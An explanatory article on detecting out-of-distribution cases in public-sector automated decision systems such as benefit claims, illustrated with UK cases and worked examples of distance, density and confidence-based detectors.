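# Novelty detection for out-of-distribution cases in public-sector decision systems

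## What makes a case new to a public decision system?

Public bodies in many countries use automated systems to decide benefit claims or to prioritise them for officials to examine. Similar systems handle visas, tax returns, school grades and reports of child abuse. Each system relies on assumptions about what cases look like, which a lawyer may have written as rules or a computer may have derived from old files. Novelty detection means trying to recognise incoming cases that fall outside those assumptions, so that a person can look at them before a wrong decision goes out. Machine learning specialists call such cases out-of-distribution (OOD), a narrower term than "unusual".

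### Rules, risk scores and language models

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. A program in Catalonia collects a household's details from several authorities and checks them against the legal conditions for keeping an energy supply when the household cannot pay. The same inputs always give the same result, according to the OECD's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Social Security*. Such a program gives a result even for a case its designers never imagined, as long as the required fields contain values.

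The computer system for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes, adds up the wages a claimant receives in each monthly "assessment period", which starts on the day of the month when the person first became entitled. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day, and her assessment period began on the last day of each month. When the last day of the month fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her employer paid her early, so two salaries counted in one period and none in the next. Her benefit fell and then rose sharply. She lost money over the year because she could not use her allowance for earnings in a month without pay.

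According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), possibly 85,000 claimants faced the same problem. The judges found very little evidence that anyone had recognised it at the design stage. In 2012 officials had told a minister that they were working on thresholds to prompt an inquiry whenever a claimant's earnings changed by more than a set amount. They were thinking of people who manipulate their pay, and the final scheme left the thresholds out. Such a check would have been a crude novelty detector and might well have caught Johnson's double salaries. The court found the refusal to fix the problem irrational. From November 2020, new rules let officials allocate a double payment to two periods, as the charity CPAG explains.

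A statistical risk score works differently. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one for Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can request before their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025, describes a classifier that learns from the outcomes of earlier requests. It uses the details of a claim to estimate the probability of fraud, and an employee reviews requests with a high probability. A classifier of this type produces a probability for any record it can read, even a request unlike all earlier ones, and the probability doesn't show whether the classifier learned from thousands of similar requests or none.

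The use of these scores is spreading. DWP is testing another machine learning model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. U.S. states that face penalties for payment errors are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan food-stamp applications, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

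The British Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. An official still decides each claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists checked every summary in the pilot and withdrew 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot was too small to test for differences in outcome across all the characteristics of applicants. Open Rights Group objects in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that a tool that writes new text can omit facts that matter to the decision. If the omitted fact is the one that makes the case unusual, the summary will make the case look ordinary.

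### Rare cases and cases from elsewhere

An invented example will help with the definitions. A council uses a model to decide claims for housing benefit, which helps tenants pay their rent. Developers trained the model on 50,000 past claims, and 10,000 new ones arrive each month. The system can read each claimant's age, income, savings, rent, household size, type of tenancy and a few other fields. The outcome is whether officials awarded benefit. The model estimates the probability of an award, and the system decides the clear cases without an official.

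The 50,000 past claims are the training cases. Statisticians treat them as draws from a probability distribution, P(X, Y), where X is the record and Y is the outcome. This training distribution describes which records occur, how often, and with what outcomes. It depends on who lives in the area, who applies, which questions are on the form, and which rules officials follow. An OOD case comes from a different population or process.

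A poorly represented case has few similar training cases, but it need not be OOD. Suppose ten of the past claims came from people who live on boats and pay mooring fees. At the same rate, two such claims will arrive each month. They come from the same process as before, so they are in distribution. But if officials made an award in six of the ten, the true rate for boat dwellers could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. With 10,000 similar claims, the uncertainty would shrink to about one percentage point either way. The model's estimate for a boat dweller is therefore either unreliable or a reflection of what happened to tenants in houses.

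Conversely, if the council absorbs a neighbouring district with similar residents and the same rules, every claim from there is strictly OOD, but the model may handle all of them well. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), offers a second definition that fits administrative work better: a case is OOD if the model cannot generalise to it, or if the model's owners do not want it to. By that definition, the council might refer the boat dweller's claim and let the model handle those from the neighbouring district. Whether a case comes from the same process as the training data still matters for the remedy, because more data from that process will help with boat dwellers, whereas a case from a different process may need different data.

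### Four kinds of novelty

A claim can be new in at least four ways, which differ in how much of what is new appears in the record. The most obvious is a value that no training case contains. For example, a claimant might report a rent of £4,000 a month when the highest past rent was £2,600, or tick a tenancy type that the council added to its form last week. A list of past values and ranges is enough to catch this.

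A case can also be new because it combines ordinary values in an unusual way. A nineteen-year-old applies with four dependants, the younger siblings she took in after their parents died. The past claims include plenty of nineteen-year-olds and plenty of households of five, but no household of five headed by a teenager. A detector that checks one field at a time will not flag her claim as new. Checking whole combinations is also difficult, because most possible combinations do not appear in past claims. Ten fields with five possible values each allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different records, and 50,000 past claims can cover at most about 0.5% of them. A useful detector therefore has to measure how much a new combination differs from familiar ones. Researchers call a slight difference near novelty and an obvious one far novelty.

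Sometimes the relevant factor is missing from the record. For example, a woman who has fled a violent partner may owe rent on two homes for some weeks. Her income is slightly too high for help with one rent, but she would qualify with two. The form has room for only one rent and no blank field to show that something is missing. Her record matches hundreds of others, so no detector that reads only the record can tell her claim from theirs, however good its method.

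The correct decision for a familiar kind of record can also change. Suppose the government lowers the savings limit for claimants from £16,000 to £10,000. A claimant with £12,000 who qualified in March no longer qualifies in April. The model still predicts an award with high confidence because it was trained on many past claims of this type.

The research literature sorts novelty differently, starting from the identity P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), where P(X) is the mix of records and P(Y | X) is the link from a record to its outcome. In covariate shift the mix changes and the link stays the same, as when a new housing estate brings in many young families. In concept shift the link changes. A third possibility is an unknown class, an outcome that did not exist in training, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls semantic shift and treats as the standard setting for novelty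 detection. For example, in April 2026 the government merged Discretionary Housing Payments in England into a new Crisis and Resilience Fund, a change that DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 1/2026* (2026) announced to councils. A model trained earlier to direct requests to the right scheme would have no category for the fund.

The two schemes overlap only in part. New values and new combinations change the mix of records. They count as covariate shift if the old link between records and decisions still holds for them, which the training cases cannot confirm. The lower savings limit is concept shift. The missing factor can produce concept shift or no shift at all. Suppose officials make an award to 10% of people with the fleeing woman's record who owe one rent, and to 90% of those who owe two. If 1% of the people with this record owe a second rent, the overall award rate is 10.8%. If the share rises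 to 20%, the rate rises to 26%, although the records look the same as before. For the model, this is concept shift. If the share stays at 1%, there is no shift, and the model still gets the woman's claim wrong even though it is in distribution.

Much of the published work concentrates on unknown classes, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers usually expect a good model to cope with covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that unknown classes and covariate shift need separate detectors. A vision system needs one to flag a bicycle if bicycles are an unknown category, and another to detect nightfall, which may worsen its performance on familiar objects. A council that only awards or refuses benefit seldom meets a new class. Its problems come mostly from changes in the mix of records and in the link between records and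 outcomes. In *Bridging the Gap*, a review of machine learning in public-sector decisions, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2023) consider a change in the link harder to address.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is a procedure that gives each case a novelty score and flags the case when the score passes a threshold. The score may be, for example, the case's distance from past claims. Referral means passing a flagged case to an official instead of letting the system decide it.

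To test a detector, its developers need cases they already know are novel. They might remove all boat dwellers from the training cases and then check whether the detector flags them. The detection rate is the share of novel cases it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases it flags. Suppose 100 of the council's 10,000 monthly claims are novel and scores run from 0 to 1. The invented figures below show what happens as the council lowers the threshold.

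| Threshold | Novel claims flagged (of 100) | Ordinary claims flagged (of 9,900) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 99 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 495 | 70% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 1,980 | 90% | 20% |

The detection rate and the false alarm rate rise together, so neither means much without the other. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random novel case scores higher than a random ordinary one. If two novel claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the novel claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

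The detector in the table has an AUROC of about 90%, calculated by joining its points with straight lines. But at the middle threshold, only 70 of the 565 claims it flags are novel, about one in eight. The AUROC does not depend on how rare novel cases are, and here ordinary claims outnumber them 99 to 1.

Many papers also report FPR95, the share of novel cases that the detector misses when it correctly passes 95% of ordinary cases, so lower is better. The name can confuse readers because the "positive" cases are the ordinary ones. The middle row of the table has a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 70%, so its FPR95 is 30%.

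### What is particular to public bodies

Much of this research concerns images, where a system can often reject an input with little consequence. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier that rejects a selfie. A council must still decide a claim that its system flags, often under a legal duty to consider the individual's circumstances, so each flag takes up an official's time.

Past decisions also determine which outcomes a public body observes. If officials wrongly refused an unusual claim and the claimant did not appeal, the file shows only a refusal. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe a similar problem in employment offices. Some job seekers found work after the office gave them priority for support. A model that does not account for this support will underestimate their risk of long-term unemployment once the office allocates help differently. If only certain groups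 received a service, its effect on anyone else is hard to estimate from the data. A region of the data can therefore contain many records but few outcomes worth learning from, and a detector that compares only the records will treat a new case there as familiar.

Random checks are a partial remedy. DWP refers a random control group of advance requests to its staff along with high-risk ones, and does not tell the employee when a referral came from the model. The random sample gives the department outcomes for requests the model would have passed. From this sample, DWP calculates that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. That figure is an average, so the model could still perform poorly on rare requests.

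Some groups are underrepresented in the data from the start. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that information about people who are hard for officials to reach costs more to collect, so training data contain too little of it. The OECD found that Kela, Finland's social security institution, has almost no Sámi-language data for its speech recognition and message sorting, and staff must keep checking the output. A detector that works as intended will flag members of such groups more often than other people. Those it flags get an official's attention but may wait longer for a decision. For advances that DWP approved after the model had selected them for review, the median payment came one day later than for those it approved automatically.

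Public policy can change overnight, and a new policy can alter how officials collect and label data. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also point to sudden events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The format of the records can change too. On 13 January 2026, the last councils in England, Scotland and Wales still using an old DWP data feed about Universal Credit claimants lost access to it. DWP says the replacement carries 73 additional items. A detector that read the new items would at first have had few or no past records to compare them with.

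Slower changes also do damage. A labour market gradually becomes less like the one in the training data, and people trying to evade a fraud model learn to change the details it relies on. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent cases, but Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues urge caution where the model's own output has shaped those cases. In policing, for example, police send more officers to a district because of a model's predictions, the officers make more arrests there, and the arrests then appear to confirm the predictions. Agencies also need technical staff to watch for such changes, but often have too few.

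The cause of a decline in a risk score's performance can be hard to establish, as DWP's score for housing benefit claims shows. In the pilot, two out of three claims marked as high-risk involved a wrong payment. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), a campaign group's account of data it obtained from DWP, reports that after three years of use the proportion among reviewed claims was one in three. Distribution shift could produce such a fall, but so could an unrepresentative pilot or early reviews that had already corrected the most obvious errors. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the two proportions alone.

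## How can a new case be compared with past ones?

A detector can find unfamiliar claims by comparing each new record with the training cases. A fall in a model's average performance does not show which claims these are. Because the comparison ignores outcomes, the detector can run alongside any decision model, and a change in the savings limit will not affect its scores.

### Ranges and combinations

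The simplest check stores the lowest and highest past value of each numerical field and a list of the categories that have occurred. It flags any record with a number outside the past range or a category not on the list. If a new claim comes from the same process as the past ones, its rent has at most a 1 in 50,001 chance of exceeding all 50,000 past rents, because each of the 50,001 rents is equally likely to be the highest. With ten numerical fields and two ends to each range, the council would get at most about four false alarms a month on average from these fields among its 10,000 claims.

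A single typing error can spoil the check. If someone once entered a rent of £26,000 instead of £2,600, the detector will accept any rent up to £26,000. The council could instead accept only the middle 99.8% of past values, but then the detector would flag about 20 ordinary claims a month for each field, and up to 200 across ten fields.

A coverage check applies the same idea to combinations of fields. Developers divide each number into bands and list the combinations of bands that occur in the past claims. There are too many combinations of all the fields to cover, but ten fields with five bands each have only 1,125 combinations of two fields and 15,000 of three, and 50,000 claims can include many of these. A check on pairs would flag the nineteen-year-old with four dependants if one of the age bands contained only teenagers. If the youngest band ran from 18 to 24, one past claimant aged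 24 with four dependants would be enough for the check to miss her.

### Distance from the average

Bands are a crude way to capture fields that move together, as income and rent usually do. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record lies from the average record and takes these relationships into account. Its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the record written as a column of numbers, and μ contains the average of each field over the training cases. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each field varies and how each pair of fields varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training cases vary little.

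For two fields, the formula is short enough to calculate by hand. Let a and b be a claimant's income and rent in standard deviations above the average, and r the correlation between the two fields. Then

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, and a claimant's income is 1.5 standard deviations below average while their rent is 1.5 above. The top line is 2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25 = 8.1, the bottom line is 0.36, and d² is 22.5. For a claimant who is 1.5 above average on both, the middle term changes sign, the top line falls to 0.9, and d² is 2.5. If the fields follow bell curves, 5% of ordinary claims have a d² above 5.99, and about one in 77,000 has a d² above 22.5.

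Each of the first claimant's values looks ordinary alone, since about 13% of claimants have incomes at least as far from the average, but the difference between the two values is unusual. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the standardised values has a standard deviation of only 0.63. This claimant's difference is 3, or 4.7 standard deviations.

The method assumes that the training cases form one roughly elliptical cloud. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this a strong assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of recent methods. In the version they describe for classifiers, each class has its own average, so the council would have one for awards and one for refusals. That may not be enough. If most awards go either to pensioners with low incomes and low rents or to working families with higher ones, the average for awards lies between the two groups, and the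 detector would give its lowest score to a record that resembles no past claimant.

### Distance from similar cases

The k-nearest-neighbours method doesn't assume that the cloud of past records has any particular shape. The computer measures the distance from the new record to each past record, usually as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their fields. It then sorts the distances and uses the k-th smallest as the novelty score. The council would need 500 million comparisons a month, which an ordinary computer can manage.

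The choice of k determines how many similar past cases a record needs to count as familiar. With k set to 5, a new boat dweller probably has five close neighbours among the ten past boat dwellers and gets a low novelty score. If k is raised to 20, at least ten of the neighbours must live on land, and the score will be higher provided the distance measure gives enough weight to the type of home. A council that considers ten cases too few to learn from should therefore choose the larger value.

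A single threshold on distance works badly when some groups are more varied than others. Suppose tenants in sheltered housing have almost identical records, typically 0.1 apart, while self-employed claimants are typically 1.0 apart. A new record 0.5 away from the sheltered tenants is odd by their standards, yet it scores lower than an ordinary self-employed claimant. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing a record's surroundings with those of its neighbours, in three steps:

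1. For each of the record's k nearest neighbours, take the distance to the record or the neighbour's own k-th nearest distance, whichever is larger.
2. Average these k distances and divide 1 by the result. This is the record's local density.
3. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by that of the record.

A result near 1 means that the record is about as crowded as its neighbours. The record near the sheltered tenants has a local density of 1/0.5 = 2 and its neighbours have 1/0.1 = 10, so its LOF is 10/2 = 5. The self-employed claimant's LOF is about 1. The method has problems with coarse administrative data, in which many claims can be identical. If a record has more than k duplicates, the average distance can be zero and the density infinite. Software avoids dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant, but a new record that differs trivially from the duplicates can then get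 an enormous score.

### Random cuts and learned boundaries

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a record from the rest. To build one tree, the computer draws a small random sample of past claims, typically 256. It picks a field at random and a random cutting point between the lowest and highest values in the sample, and splits the claims into two groups. It repeats this within each group until every claim is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. Hundreds of trees make up the forest. A new record follows the cuts in each tree, and its score is

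s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts it passes through and c is the average expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 claims. A record that needs five cuts scores 0.71, and one that needs the expected number scores 0.5.

Cao and Xiang (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, report that isolation-based methods need little computing time, memory or tuning, and cope with irrelevant fields. But all the cuts lie within the range of the sample, so a rent of £40,000 follows the same path and gets the same score as the highest rent in the sample. The method can also miss new categories entirely. If developers record each tenancy type as a separate yes-or-no field, a type that never occurred has "no" in every past case, and no tree can cut on that field. Even the boat dwellers appear in only about 5% of samples of 256. A council that uses an isolation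 forest should keep the simple range check as well.

One-class classifiers learn a boundary around the training cases. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) computes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

and flags the record if f(x) is negative. The sum adds up the record's similarity to past claims xᵢ, which fades with distance at a rate set by γ. Training chooses the weights αᵢ, most of which are zero, and the cut-off ρ. Developers specify the largest share of training cases that may fall outside the boundary. At 5%, that is at most 2,500 of the council's 50,000 claims. They must also choose γ. If it is too large, the boundary shrinks to small islands around individual claims, and if it is too small, the boundary encloses empty regions. Without examples of novel claims, it is hard to know which value is right.

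Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map every past claim to a point close to a fixed centre, then scores a new claim by its distance from that centre. This works only if novel claims land further away. A network that maps every possible record to the centre would meet the training goal perfectly but detect nothing, so designers have to restrict the network to rule this out.

### Categories, missing fields and units

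Most of these methods need columns of numbers on comparable scales, which a benefit record does not provide. Straight-line distance depends on units, so if the council measures income in pounds, a difference of £1,000 a year outweighs a difference of four people in the household. Developers usually divide each field by its standard deviation. A few very large savings accounts can inflate the standard deviation, so some developers divide by the spread of the middle half of the values instead, or take logarithms. Changing pounds to pence does not affect the Mahalanobis distance or an isolation forest, but taking logarithms can change the results of both.

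Categories are harder to handle. Coding council tenants as 1, private tenants as 2 and boat dwellers as 3 would put private tenants closer to boat dwellers than council tenants are, for no reason. Giving each type its own yes-or-no field makes any two types equally far apart, but dividing each field by its standard deviation then exaggerates the rare types. If 10 of 50,000 claims come from boat dwellers, their field has a standard deviation of 0.014, so each of them lies about 71 standard deviations from the average. A Mahalanobis detector would flag every one, whatever the rest of the record contained. Without the division, a boat dweller is no further from a council tenant than a private tenant is.

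Developers must also decide how to handle missing values. Suppose the claimant with a rent 1.5 standard deviations above average has left the income field empty. If the developers fill in the average income, d² is 6.25, just above the 5% cut-off, because a high rent seldom goes with an average income. The claim is then flagged because of a number that the developers supplied. If they instead fill in the income that the rent would predict, d² falls to 2.25 and the claim looks normal, even if the true income is unusual. A separate field that marks the income as missing at least records that none was given. It also lets the detector pick up unusual patterns of gaps, such as a claimant with neither a bank account nor a previous address.

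Some fields repeat information held in others. If the record contains wages, pensions and total income, and the first two always add up to the third, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance cannot be calculated until someone removes one of the three fields. Nearest-neighbour methods still run, but they count the same difference more than once.

### Which fields should count

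A detector that treats all fields equally may flag a claim for an unusual value that does not affect the decision. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose a method that weights each field by how much the model relies on it. They developed it for environmental maps, where a model trained on lowland data may be used to make predictions for mountains. The method identifies an "area of applicability", where the model's error should, on average, match its error in cross-validation, a test in which developers repeatedly hold back part of the training data and predict it from the rest.

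The method first standardises each field and multiplies it by the field's importance to the model. Meyer and Pebesma measure importance by shuffling the field's values among the cases and recording how much the model's error grows. The dissimilarity index is then the distance from the new case to the nearest training case, divided by the average distance between training cases. In their illustration, the nearest training case is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07.

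To find a threshold, they calculate the same index for each training case, using its nearest neighbour from a different part of the cross-validation split. The threshold is the value that 95% of training cases do not exceed. They chose 95% after running 972 simulations in which the true values were known everywhere. Inside the resulting area, the prediction error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, on an outcome that ran from 0 to 1 in their worked example. The prediction error was considerably higher outside the area. The simulations used samples of 25 to 100 places and numerical climate data, so the 95% figure may not suit 50,000 benefit claims with many categorical fields.

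The weighting reduces the council's false alarms about irrelevant fields. If rent has an importance of 1 and age 0.1, a claimant two standard deviations older than the nearest past claimant is only 0.2 away, while one whose rent differs by one standard deviation is 1.0 away. But importance is an average over the training cases. Shuffling the field that identifies boat dwellers changes at most 20 of the 50,000 records and hardly affects the model's error, so the field gets almost no weight. The boat dweller then looks like any other tenant with the same income and rent. The weighting can therefore hide circumstances that matter a great deal to a few people.

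A single nearby training case is enough to give a new case a low dissimilarity index, even if that training case is unusual or an error. Later software also counts the training cases within the threshold distance of the new case, as *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) explains. A council could use this count to tell whether a claim resembles one past claim or a thousand.

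### When density models prefer foreign data

A density model estimates p(x), how densely the training distribution is packed around the record x, and flags records where the density is low. Density is not itself a probability. It is closer to probability per pound of income, per year of age and so on. A modern version, the normalizing flow, passes the record through a series of reversible steps, f, which turn the training distribution into a standard bell curve. The model then calculates

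log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J|

The first term is the log density of the bell curve at the record's new position. The second term measures how much f stretches the space around x. If a record has only one field and its values follow a bell curve, f only has to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation.

Such models can give higher densities to unfamiliar data than to new data of the kind they were trained on, although researchers expected the opposite. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The result was 3.46 bits for new photographs of animals and vehicles and only 2.39 for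 house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on images of clothing similarly gave higher densities to handwritten digits. Two other types of density model showed the same effect, and averaging five flows did not correct it. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to animals and vehicles.

Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the other data. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them in all three colour channels. For a simplified flow, an approximate formula then gives the house numbers a higher log density, whatever parameter values the model learns. Making images greyer, which reduces their variation, also raised their density.

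A record can also be unusual because it is too close to average. If records have 100 unrelated fields, each measured in standard deviations from its average, a genuine claimant's squared deviations add up to about 100, and nearly always to between 60 and 140. For a fabricated claim with the average value in every field, the sum is 0. No real person is that average, yet this record has the highest possible probability density and the smallest possible Mahalanobis distance.

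One response is to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes a test of whether an input belongs to the model's "typical set", the region from which nearly all its samples come. The test would catch the fabricated claim. It succeeded on many of the difficult image pairs, but its results for the same pair varied drastically between models.

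Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that flows fail because they learn to predict each pixel from its neighbours, which usually have similar colours. A flow can achieve a high density this way, and the prediction works just as well on house numbers as on animals. Detection improved when they redesigned the flow or trained it on high-level features of the images instead of pixels.

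Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. They therefore combine the density at a point with an estimate of how many directions the data can vary in near that point.

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that the models estimate density incorrectly. A distribution of animal and vehicle images would not be expected to produce a house number, so the correct density for house numbers is zero. They object to the typical-set explanation because it requires the two distributions to overlap. With overlap, no method can separate them perfectly, and an inaccurate model can even detect novelty better than a perfect one. Their assumption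 of no overlap is plausible for these images but usually not for benefit claims, because people in a new situation often have records that someone in an old situation could also have had.

### Is low density the same as novelty?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better density estimates would not guarantee that anomalies are detected. Their principle is that, with unlimited data, a case should not become anomalous just because the same information is recorded on a different scale. Density breaks this principle because changing the scale of a field with a reversible function f divides the density by the slope of f.

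The way a council records savings can change which of two claimants is in the less dense region, even when the information about them is the same. If the council records savings in pounds, the density might be 0.0005 per pound at £100 and 0.00001 per pound at £10,000. The claimant with £10,000 is then in a region 50 times less dense. If the council stores the natural logarithm of savings instead, each density must be multiplied by the amount, because the slope of the logarithm is 1 divided by the amount. The densities become 0.05 and 0.1, so the claimant with £100 is now in the less dense region.

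Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of scale can produce almost any ranking of cases by density. They also show how to swap the densities of an ordinary case and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness. These constructions are contrived, but developers routinely choose between scales when they express amounts in pounds or as logarithms.

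Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of categories can have a similar effect, although categories do not stretch in this way. If 60% of claimants are private tenants and the form divides them into twelve equal groups by type of landlord, each group contains 5% of claimants, and a private tenant looks twelve times rarer than in a single category.

Their preferred remedy is to divide the density by a second one, p(x)/p_B(x), where p_B describes a background population. A change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels out. The developers must then choose the background, which determines the kind of novelty they are looking for. The council could create this background by shuffling each field separately across past claims, which preserves the incomes and the rents but breaks the link between them. The ratio would be very low for the claimant with a low income and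 a high rent. It would be high for a claimant whose income and rent are both extreme but consistent with each other, so the detector would miss that kind of novelty.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no single detector can be best against every kind of novelty, so the council has to choose which kinds it cares about. A detector reduces each record to one number, and many different records share the same number. If a new population differs only in which of those records it contains, the scores have the same distribution as before and the detector does no better than guessing. For instance, the Mahalanobis distance gives two claimants the same score if one is as far above average on every field as the other is below. If everyone with a below-average income and rent stopped applying, and claimants equally far above average on both took their place, the scores would not change.

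### Density models on tables

The danger may be smaller for records than the image results suggest. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained a simple flow on each of 47 tables. It gave anomalies a higher density than normal cases more often than not on only one table, which was about yeast. Eight of the 13 other detectors also did worse than guessing on that table, so Kim and colleagues attribute the result to the data and not to the flow. However, they count such a reversal as a failure of density models only if most other detectors do clearly better. A council using a flow that passes this test could still find that it ranks cases the wrong way round.

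They give two reasons for the difference. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 fields, whereas even a small colour image has thousands of values, and the tables' fields are less redundant than the values in an image. Kim and colleagues estimated how many directions each dataset really varies in and divided that by its number of fields or image values. The result was at most 2% for four standard image sets and between 39% and 81% for four of the tables.

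The number of fields is only part of the explanation. When Kim and colleagues compressed images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for one pair of image sets rose from 8% to 35%, which is still worse than guessing. An administrative table whose fields are mostly calculated from one another could also behave more like an image than the 47 tables they tested. They also chose each detector's settings by its average score on those same tables, which a council without labelled examples of novel claims could not do.

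Older methods such as isolation forests, nearest neighbours, LOF and one-class SVMs remain competitive with newer ones on tables, according to *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026). Many leading neural methods add noise to records, or transform them in other ways, and learn how normal records respond. Much of the wider field has moved towards large pretrained models of images and text. The datasets for testing OOD detectors listed in the survey by Lu and colleagues contain images, text, audio and graphs, but no tables of records about people.

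## Can a model's own confidence reveal an unfamiliar case?

Distance and density detectors need a second model alongside the one that decides claims. The council could instead use the decision model itself, which already gives each claim a probability of an award, and have the system refer any claim with a probability close to 50%. This adds almost no work, but it detects unfamiliar records only if they happen to get less extreme probabilities than familiar ones.

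### Confidence, entropy and energy

Neural networks usually calculate a raw score, or logit, for each possible outcome. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the logit for outcome i. If a claim has a logit of 3 for an award and 1 for a refusal, the exponentials are 20.1 and 2.7, so the probability of an award is 88%. The maximum softmax probability, often called confidence, is the probability of the most likely outcome. A detector based on it flags records with low confidence.

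In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this score on images, text and speech. With a classifier of animals and vehicles, it distinguished familiar photographs from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. It did worse when the new cases resembled the training data. For a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 80% for words from tweets but only 61% for words from weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The program's average confidence on the weblog words was 93%.

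A classifier of handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%. Using confidence to separate noise from real digits still gave an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got even higher confidence. The council therefore couldn't interpret a confidence of 91% without comparing it with the model's usual confidence on ordinary claims.

Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

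H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits when one outcome has a probability of 100%, and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. With three outcomes, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% give 1 bit, while 50%, 25% and 25% give 1.5 bits, although the confidence is 50% in both cases. With only two outcomes, entropy and confidence always rank claims by uncertainty in the same order, so a council that only awards or refuses benefit gains nothing by switching between them.

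The energy score uses the logits before softmax discards their overall level. In its simplest form it is

E = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

and a detector flags records with high energy. Suppose one claim has logits of 10 and 5, and another has 3 and −2. The difference is 5 in both cases, so both get a confidence of 99.3%, but their energies are −10.0 and −3.0. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show a real pair of this kind. A familiar photograph and a house number had confidences of 100% and 99%, and energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

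Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets. Training the model further to give higher energy to a large collection of other unfamiliar images reduced the FPR95 to 3.3%, but a council seldom has such a collection of unfamiliar claims.

Energy may also be useless for a yes-or-no decision. Many models for such decisions calculate only one logit, which is equivalent to fixing the logit for a refusal at 0. The energy is then log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an award, so it contains no information beyond p, and the detector would flag the most confident refusals as unfamiliar. If a network has two logits, adding the same number to both changes the energy but not the probabilities. The ordinary training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it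 does not fix the level of the energy, although Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower it for familiar records.

### Hard claims and unfamiliar claims

A probability near 50% can arise because the recorded information does not settle the outcome or because the model has few similar cases to learn from. Suppose the model gives both a private tenant and a boat dweller a 60% chance of an award. The past claims include 10,000 like the tenant's, and officials made an award in 6,000 of them, depending on details the form does not record. More such claims would not make the decision easier to predict. The boat dweller's 60% comes from only ten claims, so the true rate is far less certain.

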